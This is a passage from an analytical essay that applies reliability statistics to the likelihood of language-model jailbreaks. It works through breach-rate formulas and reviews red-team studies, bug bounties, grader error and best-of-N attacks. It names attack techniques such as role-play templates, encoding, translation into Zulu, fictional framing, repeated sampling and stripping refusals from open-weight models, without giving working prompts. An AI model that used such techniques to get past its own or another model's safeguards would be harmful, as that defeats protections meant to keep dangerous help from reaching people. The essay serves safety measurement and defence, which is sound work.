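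Within the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, so a constant rate seemed to work there. Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that ordinary reliability methods might apply. The thesis more cautiously calls the exponential model "not improbable". That is about as much as such a test can establish, because failing to reject a distribution doesn't show that it is right, especially with a modest number of breaches. The students also had permission to attack a 1990s system that they could break into repeatedly. The experiment needed such a system, and Littlewood and colleagues had recommended starting with systems of modest security because a system that nobody breaks produces no data.

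Over the whole attack, the breach rate starts low, rises and then falls, so a single exponential distribution, which assumes a constant rate, doesn't fit. The thesis outlines phase-type modelling as one remedy. The analyst chains several stages together, each with its own constant rate. For example, an attacker might spend an average of 20 hours learning, with almost no chance of success, and then enter a stage with a rate of one breach per 50 hours.

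For current language models, the middle phase may be shrinking. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with four families of automated attack. The models stopped almost all attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way, and most of the attacks that succeeded were ones that adapt after each refusal. If the established methods no longer work, attackers of a well-defended model start in something like the innovative phase, where the Chalmers data give the least support for a constant rate.

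### From effort back to time

A company needs to know the chance of a breach this month, rather than per 1,000 hours of attackers' effort. Littlewood and colleagues point out that this requires modelling both how breaches occur as effort accumulates and how effort accumulates over time. They modelled only the first, partly because attackers' effort over time is hard to observe, and partly because resistance to a given effort seemed to them a property of the system itself. A hazard analysis has to combine the two to estimate the monthly chance.

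With a constant breach rate λ and total effort A(t) by day t, the combined formula is:

P(breach by t) = 1 − exp(−λ × A(t))

If λ for the chat assistant is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, and attackers together spend five hours a day on it, they spend 150 hours in a 30-day month and the chance of a breach is 1 − exp(−0.15), or 14%. If they spend 100 hours a day, the total is 3,000 hours and the chance is 95%. The assistant is the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the extra time attackers spend on it.

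The 95% treats λ as known, which it never is. Suppose the developer's best guess is still one per 1,000 hours, but with a spread of possible values around it. A simple choice is an exponential prior, a distribution for λ itself that gives small values the most weight and has a mean of 1 per 1,000 hours. Averaging exp(−λA) over that distribution gives a short formula:

P(no breach) = 1,000 / (1,000 + A)

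For 3,000 hours, that is 1,000/4,000, or 25%, so the chance of a breach drops from 95% to 75%.

| Effort in 30 days | λ known exactly | λ uncertain, same mean |
|---|---|---|
| 150 hours | 14% | 13% |
| 3,000 hours | 95% | 75% |

Knowing less about λ makes the system look safer because a 95% chance of a breach can fall much further than it can rise. If the true λ is three times the best guess, the chance rises from 95% to 99.99%. If it is a tenth of the best guess, the chance falls to 26%, and the exponential prior gives a probability of nearly 10% that λ is at least that low. With 150 hours of effort, the chance has room to move in both directions, so the uncertainty hardly matters. The 75% also depends on a prior that gives weight to very small values of λ. A developer who has read AISI's record of breaking every system might choose a less optimistic prior and get a figure between 75% and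 95%.

Hours of attack without a breach then lower the estimate. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a public bug bounty, a contest with rewards for finding flaws, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Entrants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. If the developer of the chat assistant got the same result, the formula would become 2,000/(2,000 + A), the expected λ would halve, and the chance of a breach in the next 3,000 hours would be 60%. Without a prior, 1,000 hours with no breach rule out only rates above about three breaches per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence, which is far from showing that the true rate is low.

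The hour may be a poor unit of effort here. 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, so many of them were probably quick rewordings or scripted, and retrying one prompt also counts as effort. The entrants also found two jailbreaks that worked on particular simple tasks, so λ for "any jailbreak" was two per 1,000 hours in the same contest. A breach rate therefore needs a definition of the breach as well as the hour.

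The formula also adds everyone's hours together, as though 1,000 amateurs working for an hour each were equivalent to one specialist working for 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues wrote down this version for independent, similar attackers and called it "very naïve". They asked whether a system falls to accumulated knowledge, which many small efforts might supply, or only to a single effort above some threshold. One easy repair is to give each group its own rate:

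P(breach by t) = 1 − exp(−(λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂ + …))

Suppose amateurs spend 3,000 hours attacking a system and achieve one breach per 10,000 hours, while specialists spend 40 hours and achieve one per 100. The expected number of breaches is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which gives about a 50% chance of at least one. The specialists contribute more of this risk in 40 hours than the amateurs do in 3,000, so a developer who monitors only the volume of suspicious traffic would be watching the smaller part of the risk.

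### What moves effort, and what moves the rate

Littlewood and colleagues expect reward to determine how much effort an attacker is willing to make. The reward can be money, revenge, curiosity or personal satisfaction, and getting caught counts as a negative reward. A well-publicised launch can attract effort because attackers get satisfaction from being the first to break the new model. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, but Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

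In the formula, publicity changes A(t) but not λ. If attackers spend five hours a day on the chat assistant for 20 days and then, after a newspaper story, 100 hours a day for ten, the month's total is 1,100 hours and the chance of a breach is 67%. A forecast that assumed five hours a day all month would have given 14%.

A published jailbreak raises threat and vulnerability together. AISI's expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique against one model. Ten minutes per success is six successes an hour, or 6,000 times the rate of one per 1,000 hours. Publication also brings in people who would never have searched for a technique themselves. Cox warned about this correlation in the formula that multiplies threat by vulnerability.

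| Event | Effort per day | Breaches per hour of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Launch or news story | Jumps, then fades | Little direct effect |
| Published jailbreak | Rises as copyists arrive | Enormous for copyists until the developer blocks it |
| Patch | Falls as copyists leave | Drops back, possibly to the old level |
| Model update | May rise, since there is something new to break | Can go either way |
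| Automated attackers | Rises with the computing budget | Depends on how one counts a machine's hour |

A patch also limits how long a discovery stays useful. Suppose attackers put in a hours a day and each new jailbreak works for an average of w days before the developer blocks it. If the discoveries are independent, a standard result from the theory of queues gives the share of time during which at least one jailbreak works:

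1 − exp(−λ × a × w)

With 100 hours a day and λ at one per 1,000 hours, a new jailbreak turns up every ten days on average. If the developer takes two weeks to block each one, at least one works 75% of the time. If the developer takes a day, this falls to 10%, although the model is no harder to break. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of GPT-6 Astra, promises a rapid-response programme that runs day and night. The formula assumes that the developer notices every jailbreak, but a careful attacker who keeps one private can go on using it for much longer than w.

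Developers can't patch open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so w in the formula becomes infinite. AISI points out that the developer no longer hosts the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals.

Automated attacks make it hard to measure attacker effort in hours. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6 in 2026. AISI's testers then found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of their testing, often within hours. They had help that real attackers lack, such as the exact wording of the policy and live feedback from the filters. Even so, an hour of an informed expert's work is not equivalent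 to an hour of chip time, and a model that uses one λ for both would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The best-known evidence of a trend in the effort needed to find jailbreaks comes from AISI's tests of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025. An expert found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system in ten minutes, using a vulnerability that was already public. Finding one in the second took over seven hours and required a new technique. AISI describes this as a fortyfold increase in effort and expects that a novice would need far longer.

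The two searches are two draws from the distribution of E. Under a constant breach rate, a single search of seven hours is consistent with an average search time anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the second search would last at least 42 times as long as the first by chance about once in 43 tries. An improvement is therefore likely, and the need for a new technique makes it likelier, but "fortyfold" is a very rough measure of its size. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

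The increase was also limited to certain kinds of request and certain companies' models. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the times ranged from half an hour to five hours. AISI attributes most of this difference to how much each company spends on defences, and more capable models weren't much harder to attack. In an AISI competition, scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance. There is therefore no reason to expect λ to fall just because models become more capable, and a developer can't assume its own λ will follow the trend of a competitor that has spent more on defences.

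In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) measured the complexity of users' messages in 2.2 million real conversations with language models, including some from hacking events, using metrics such as length, variety of words and predictability. Conversations they classed as jailbreaks were hardly more complex than the rest. In the one collection that covered a long enough period, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same from month to month. The models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attribute to an update of the underlying models.

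The study concludes that there is no escalating arms race and that human ingenuity sets a practical limit on jailbreaks. Its data don't support conclusions that strong. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a program rated both the user's messages and the model's replies as toxic, whatever the user intended. An exchange of obscene jokes with a chatbot would therefore count, while a polite, successful request for help with a break-in might not. Word counts and compressibility also don't measure how clever a jailbreak is, since a short, plain sentence can contain a new idea. The study does show fairly well that the tone and style of ordinary users' messages stayed stable while the models changed, so most of the change came from the defenders.

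Davies expects the opposite for determined attackers. In two years of testing, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improved. The two findings are compatible because they concern different people. In the formula with separate groups, they would suggest a fairly steady λ₁ for casual users between updates, and a λ₂ for specialists that depends on how attackers and defenders improve relative to each other.

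### Finding the day the rate changed

A change-point model assumes one constant breach rate up to a certain date, the change point, and a different one afterwards. This suits language models because their updates arrive all at once. When the date is known, the analyst can stop using the earlier data.

OpenAI's results on a fixed set of jailbreaks show how large the jumps between models can be. GPT-5.5 withstood 11.5% of the high-risk biology attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra 97.3%. For cyberattack requests the figures were 57%, 59% and 91.5%. A smooth trend fitted to the first two models would have predicted slightly worse biology results for Astra. Resistance also varies within a model family. The smaller and cheaper GPT-6 Luna withstood 73.8% of the biology attacks, so an operator who switched from Astra to Luna to save money would create a change point, with 26% of these attacks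 getting through instead of 3%.

These figures cover a fixed collection of attacks. A new model may resist all of them because its developer trained it against similar attacks, and the figures don't measure how many hours people will need to find an attack outside the collection.

When the date of a change is unknown, the analyst can estimate it by trying each possible date, fitting one rate before it and another after it, and choosing the date that makes the record most probable. A simpler method is to check each day's count for an unusually high number. Suppose the chat assistant's monitors normally catch two successful jailbreaks a day. If these occurred independently, nine or more in a day would happen by chance about once in eleven years, so a day with nine would be good evidence that something had changed. The developer would do better to count the accounts or distinct techniques involved,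 because one person with a working jailbreak can easily produce nine successes in a day.

A jump in successful attacks can come from a change in effort or in λ, and the logs alone may not show which. One way to separate the two is to have a red team work the same number of hours every week, so that a change in its results suggests a change in λ. This works less well if the team learns, and OpenAI says that outside testers who return for launch after launch build up their knowledge and techniques.

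Red teams can also help correct the count of breaches. Littlewood and colleagues note that a system's owner doesn't see every breach, and suggest comparing the breaches the owner detects during a test with all those that occurred. If a red team gets through 20 times and the monitors detect 12 of these breaches, the developer should probably multiply its count of real breaches by about 1.7, provided real attackers are no better at hiding than the red team.

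The main weakness of change-point models is that they explain jumps after they have happened. They cannot predict the next jump unless it comes from a release that the developer has scheduled.

### Counting down the remaining flaws

Software engineers also use reliability growth models for rates that change. They repair the fault behind each failure, so failures should become rarer, and a curve fitted to the times between failures predicts the time to the next one. Littlewood and colleagues suggested that a security equivalent would plot breaches against attackers' effort rather than time.

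A classic version, published by Jelinski and Moranda in 1972, assumes that the program starts with N faults, each adding the same amount φ to the failure rate. After i repairs, the rate is φ × (N − i). Suppose the chat assistant has ten hidden weaknesses and attackers find each at a rate of one per 10,000 hours. The breach rate is then one per 1,000 hours at first, one per 2,000 hours after five repairs, and one per 10,000 hours when one weakness is left.

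Developers repair jailbreaks in this way. OpenAI reports that the best universal jailbreak its automated search found for GPT-5.6 had a 10% success rate on cybersecurity tasks, which fell to 0% after further work on the safeguards. It also retests old jailbreaks on new models, which helps catch repaired weaknesses that have returned.

The assumption of a fixed N fails. A model update can remove weaknesses that nobody had found and add others, and an attacker who invents a new technique in effect increases N without any change to the model. Repairs can also be narrow. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported before the launch of GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A growth model would count each repair as one weakness fewer, even though attackers might need only a small variation to succeed again.

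The attackers' improvement also gets into the data. If an experienced red team needs seven hours this year and seven hours next year, the safeguards may have stood still, or they may have improved just as fast as the team did. A growth curve can't distinguish the two cases, and they have different implications for an attacker who is starting from nothing. (Ratings of how much skill a jailbreak takes go out of date for a similar reason, as public tools improve.)

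Extrapolation looks even worse. Another fortyfold increase after the seven-hour search would have meant a search of about 280 hours for the next generation, but in 2026 AISI's testers were finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks concerned cyberattacks instead of biology and the testers had inside information. The difference is still a good reason not to put a fortyfold trend into a hazard analysis.

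### Forecasting a week at a time

An analyst who can't predict jumps can forecast over short periods and re-estimate often, giving less weight to old data. The uncertain λ from earlier makes this easy. An exponential prior with a mean of one per 1,000 hours behaves like a record of one breach in 1,000 hours, so the estimate after some real data is:

λ = (1 + breaches) / (1,000 + hours)

The analyst can make old data fade by halving its weight every week. Suppose attackers spend 700 hours a week on the chat assistant and never get in. After a year, the ordinary formula gives an estimated rate of one breach per 37,400 hours, or about a 2% chance of a breach in the next week. With fading, the weighted hours are 700 + 350 + 175 and so on, which never total more than 1,400. The estimated rate therefore can't fall below one breach per 2,400 hours, which keeps the estimated chance of a breach in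 the next week at about 25% or higher.

Discounting old data deliberately limits how much a long record without successful attacks lowers the estimated likelihood. This is appropriate if the developer has recently replaced the model, because most of the past year's evidence then concerns a model that is no longer in use. If nothing has changed, discounting discards good evidence and overstates the risk. The discount rate is therefore a guess about how often conditions change, and the record of past updates and published jailbreaks is the natural basis for it.

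Fading also makes the estimate unstable. One breach after the quiet year would double it, from one per 2,400 hours to one per 1,200. A developer who loosened or tightened the safeguards each time the estimate changed this way would be reacting largely to luck. The problem is worse when breaches are rare, as they should be for the systems with the most dangerous capabilities.

Even a short forecast can miss a jump in likelihood that comes the day after the analyst makes it. The forecast period should therefore be no longer than the developer can tolerate being wrong, which depends on how fast the developer can respond. One published safety case against misuse looks a month ahead. If copying an attack on a chat assistant takes ten minutes, a great many people could do it within a month, unless the developer checks daily for new techniques and can restrict the model the same day.

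## What do jailbreak tests say about likelihood?

For language models, the evidence for a figure such as one breach per 1,000 hours comes mostly from tests. Testers apply jailbreaks to a list of harmful requests, send them to a model and report the attack success rate, which is the percentage of attempts that succeed. This percentage is not a number of breaches per hour, though an analyst may be tempted to copy it into the likelihood column of a hazard analysis.

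A jailbreak test's success rate estimates only the vulnerability in the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. The analyst still has to judge how many people will try, so a 5% success rate, even from a perfect test, doesn't mean a 5% chance of harm this year. The percentage also depends on which requests the testers picked, which attacks they used, how many tries they allowed and how they decided that an answer was harmful.

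### Four choices behind one percentage

Researchers don't agree on how to measure a jailbreak's success rate. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three definitions in use. Testers can average over all attempts, count a request as broken if any of N attempts works, or count it as broken if any of several variants of the attack works. Each definition gives a correct figure, but the figures can differ. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests ten times each, and 20 of them break on half the tries while the rest never break. The average success rate is 10%, but 20% of the requests broke at least once. If a variant of the attack breaks a different 20 requests, the rate for the two variants together is 40%.

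The gap between 20% and 40% matters to a developer who fixes only the failures a test reported. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, for two families of attack, the best single setting failed on requests where other settings of the same attack succeeded.

The choice of requests can matter just as much. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues got unsafe answers to 1.6% of plain requests about violent crime and 20.3% of plain requests for sexual content. With jailbreaks, the figures were 16.7% and 17.7%, so the difference nearly disappeared. The samples are small, and the 1.6% represents three unsafe answers out of 192.

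Success rates also varied by type of attack. Role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while attacks that scrambled or encoded the text did so between 12% and 15% of the time. The benchmark's overall rate of about 19% is an average over all the attacks, but a real attacker who knows which kind works best has no reason to use the others.

Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise the jailbreak and refuse it, the model may fail to understand a scrambled request, or the grader may fail to understand the answer, but they could not tell which had happened. This matters for a hazard analysis, since a model that is safe only because it can't read the request may stop being safe when its developer makes it more capable.

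### Who marks the answers

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers usually use a program to grade them. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests, and graded the results in three ways. The crudest grader searched for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

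One of the attacks translated the requests into languages with relatively little written material, such as Zulu. Its success rate was 96.0% by the crude grader, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the language model. The researchers read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

Graders don't differ simply in strictness. For an attack that hides the request in a fictional scenario, the classifier found no successes and the language model found 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such disagreements don't show which grader is wrong. Someone has to label answers by hand to find out.

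Maple and colleagues checked their grader against 859 answers, most of them labelled by a single person. It passed 16.4% of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as harmful. The grader must raise fewer false alarms on the benchmark itself, because at a 37.9% rate a model that never gave a harmful answer would still score about 38%, and the eight models averaged 19% under attack. The false alarm rate on the benchmark is unknown, so the usual correction of working backwards from the error rates to the true figure isn't possible. MLCommons instead grades each model relative to a reference model, which removes the errors that affect all models equally.

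Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. The MLCommons team sometimes could not reproduce published rates, partly because some researchers count anything short of a refusal as a success, while others require an answer that fulfils the harmful request.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

The amount of work it takes to find an attack that keeps working is more useful for estimating likelihood. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, measured this for the flagship models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The group collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums, which combine in more than 100 million valid ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

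The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area. Testing every combination in full would have cost too much, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per area and continued only where it worked on at least half.

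| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The two middle columns show how much the success rate against the same model depends on the attacker. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Timm and colleagues found that the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more efficiently.

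The $58 is what the team spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For cyberattacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a figure of $24 on Grok 4.5, calculated the same way. Its appendix also estimates the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure that it works. Treating near-identical jailbreaks as partial duplicates, it gets $206 for the same model and area, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick screening and tests every candidate thoroughly.

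That is a fortyfold range for one weakness. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions, so it seems reliable. The dollar amounts are much less reliable, and they also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so an analyst shouldn't compare $58 with a criminal's budget.

The automatic graders also miss some jailbreaks. In a check against 600 hand-labelled answers, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. At that miss rate, an attack that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. In biology they missed 33%, so even an attack that worked every time would score about 67%.

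The team found no universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because some successes were missed. The misses probably aren't evenly spread, though, since the same method found ten such jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

### Zero out of a thousand

Statisticians call the entry "more than $14,200" a censored result, because the test ended before the event it was meant to record had happened. Similarly, a doctor who follows patients for five years knows only that those still alive at the end survived for more than five years.

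A censored result still puts a limit on the rate. Let p be the share of all the possible combinations that are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random draws include none of them is:

P(none in 1,000) = (1 − p)^1,000

If a share p of all combinations are working jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random tries all fail is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. If p were any higher, the chance of no successes would be below 5%, so the test rules out higher values with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of tries. Even 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000 working jailbreaks.

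The expert's 500 attacks can't be added to the 1,000 random ones to make a sample of 1,500, because the expert chose them. They may still be better evidence than the random ones, because none succeeded, even though the same expert's attacks worked 77% of the time on another model.

The $14,200 is this limit converted into money. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five areas, and for biology on Grok 4.5, a model with hundreds of universal jailbreaks in other areas. The figure therefore reflects how much testing FAR.AI did, and the true cost for Claude Fable 5 could be $15,000 or $15 million. If the team had run 10,000 random attacks and still found nothing, the limit would have been about ten times higher for the same models.

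The limit also applies only to this set of attacks, which were all static, meaning they were written in advance and didn't change in response to the model. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search for a weakness by trial and error against the live model, because running them on this scale would have been too expensive. They accept that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. FAR.AI's result of zero doesn't contradict this, because the two teams used different attacks.

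### Two months, then a week

People who are paid to break a system resemble real attackers more closely. The best-documented case is Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a Claude model protected by a prototype. About 183 actively took part over two months, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

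They worked for an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range from 3,242 to 7,417, and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions. One report seemed to, but it turned out to exploit a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the filters, which let through a little text after they had already raised the alarm. (An attacker wouldn't care about the distinction, and a hazard analysis should count it.)

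The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company couldn't have sold it. This weakens the result, because a filter can block every attack by refusing everything. On the other hand, the most successful participants were mainly exploiting weaknesses in the grading, which strengthens the result. They reworded questions until the questions were nearly harmless, or got very long answers that collected points through volume.

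A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of a random sample of the participants' messages. The rate was 14% with ordinary safety training and 0.5% with the filters. Since the highest possible score was 16%, the 14% rate means that ordinary safety training gave little protection.

The questions also varied widely in difficulty. Four reports got an answer to the hardest question and more than 30 got an answer to the easiest, so a test with ten easier questions might well have had a different result.

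*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a public jailbreak test that Anthropic ran for a week in February 2025, using a protected model and eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

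Finding no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours is hardly different, as an estimate of the rate, from finding one in 3,700 hours. If universal jailbreaks turn up once per 3,700 hours on average, a 4,720-hour test will find none about 28% of the time, or 8% of the time if the borderline case is also counted. The comparison is rough because the tests used different questions and possibly different versions of the filters. Still, a developer who had set the likelihood to "improbable" after the first test would have read far too much into finding no universal jailbreaks.

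All four successes in the public test came in the last two days. If participants had worked equally hard every day without getting any better, the chance of that would be under 1%. They were probably learning, and the company had also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day. An average over the week hides this rise in the success rate.

Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions to find out. The company also did not update the filters during the week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and blocked new techniques.

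*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the filters that needs about a fortieth as much computation as the filter it was compared with and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that by May 2026 an automated attack could get past the filters Anthropic had deployed on three of its models with little loss in answer quality, and concludes that a well-resourced attacker could do this. The 1,700 hours of testing are still useful evidence, since most attackers are not well resourced.

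### Static and adaptive tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly how much a test's result depends on whether the attack adapts to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used methods tuned to each defence, including automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and the success rate was above 90% for most of the 12.

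The inventors usually tested their defences only against a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, or with a general-purpose attack program that they hadn't adjusted to the defence. Training a model to resist a fixed list is fairly easy, but it may do little to stop new attacks. One defence, for example, adds optimised text that is meant to make a model resist harmful requests. Its inventors developed it against earlier attacks, and two adaptive attacks got past it 96% and 98% of the time. Similarly, in the competition, the human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the static attack succeeded in none.

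(Prompt injection shows a similar gap. On one small model, the strongest attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when it was static and 41.8% when it was adaptive, according to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026).)

The success rate in a jailbreak test is not a likelihood, whether it is 90% or near zero. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power. They wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, and state that they weren't trying to find out how hard that would be. They also warn against comparing their figures across defences, because they tested each one the way its inventors had.

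Static and adaptive tests seem to suit different rows of the analysis. A static test is a reasonable guide to what people can do by copying a jailbreak from a forum, provided the test's collection of jailbreaks is recent. An adaptive test gives some idea of what specialists can do with enough time. These two groups needed separate breach rates when attackers' hours were added up. A developer with only static results knows almost nothing about the specialists, who may account for more of the risk.

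### A hundred tries, or ten thousand

Some attackers just repeat the same request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small, older model, in their original wording. With one attempt per request, none of the three graders found any harmful answers. With 100 attempts per request, the language-model grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

Part of that may be grading error, which has more effect when attempts are repeated. If a grader had FAR.AI's false-alarm rate of 2.3% and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one of 100 harmless answers about 90% of the time. Some of the answers were also incoherent or off topic. Still, a model that refuses once may not refuse every time, so it matters how many attempts it takes to get a harmful answer.

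Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding for any harmful request, and the attempts are independent. The share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded after N tries is then 0.99^N, which is 37% after 100 tries and practically zero after 10,000.

Some requests are harder than others, so a better model lets the chance vary between requests. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. With α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, the average chance per try is still 1%, but half of the requests have a chance below about 0.5%, and roughly one in forty has a chance above 5%.

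| Tries | Unbroken if every request has a 1% chance | Unbroken if the chance varies, with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 22% |
| 10,000 | Practically none | 7% |

A test with one try per request can't tell these two models apart, and ten tries barely can. They part company later because the easy requests break early and leave the hard ones behind. Among the requests that survive 100 tries, the average chance on the next try is no longer 1% but 0.33%. After 10,000 tries it is about one in 20,000. (Uncertainty about the breach rate lowered the chance of a breach over many hours for much the same reason.)

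Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the exact formula. It uses the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole:

share unbroken after N tries = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

When N is large, this is close to a constant times N^(−α), which is a power law. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as many tries leave a tenth as many requests unbroken. In the example, 22% are unbroken after 1,000 tries and 2.2% after 100,000. The more requests are nearly unbreakable, the smaller α is and the longer the attacker has to keep trying.

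This explains a pattern that *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) first reported for an attack that repeats the same request with small random changes to its form. The success rate followed roughly a straight line on suitable logarithmic scales, as a power law does. If every request had the same chance of success, the share of requests not yet broken would fall far too quickly to produce that line. The successes also looked random. When given lists of variations that had worked and variations that had failed, language models identified no difference between them.

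A power law makes it possible to forecast the success rate over more tries. Feng and colleagues tried each request 100 times, estimated α and predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against one OpenAI model, the random changes had a lower success rate than a more sophisticated attack at first but a higher one by the 15th try, so a ranking based on single tries would have misled anyone worried about persistent attackers.

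The Beta curve doesn't always fit. In the data of *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests broke on nearly every try, while a large share never broke in 100. The paper therefore adds a group of requests with no chance of breaking. This is a strong assumption, because a request with a one in 1,000 chance of breaking on each try would survive all 100 about 90% of the time, and so look the same as an unbreakable one. Over 10,000 tries, nearly all such requests would break, unlike the unbreakable ones.

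In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. The paper borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which particles sit in traps and escape when a random jolt is large enough. Here each request has a barrier that keeps the language model's answer safe, and each random change to the request adds a random amount to the barrier's height. The randomness in the language model's choice of words supplies the jolts, and the chance of a harmful answer falls exponentially as the total height rises. Biroli finds that barrier heights follow a bell curve across requests, which gives fewer nearly unbreakable requests than the Beta distribution does. As a result, the exponent rises slowly with the number of tries, whereas a power law keeps it fixed.

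The difference can be large. With the values that Biroli fitted to one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the formula leaves 37% of requests unbroken after 100 tries, when the exponent is about 0.5. A power law that kept this exponent would leave 3.7% unbroken after 10,000 tries. Biroli's formula leaves 0.4%, because its exponent has risen to 1.5 by then. The power law would therefore make the model look about nine times as resistant as Biroli's formula does.

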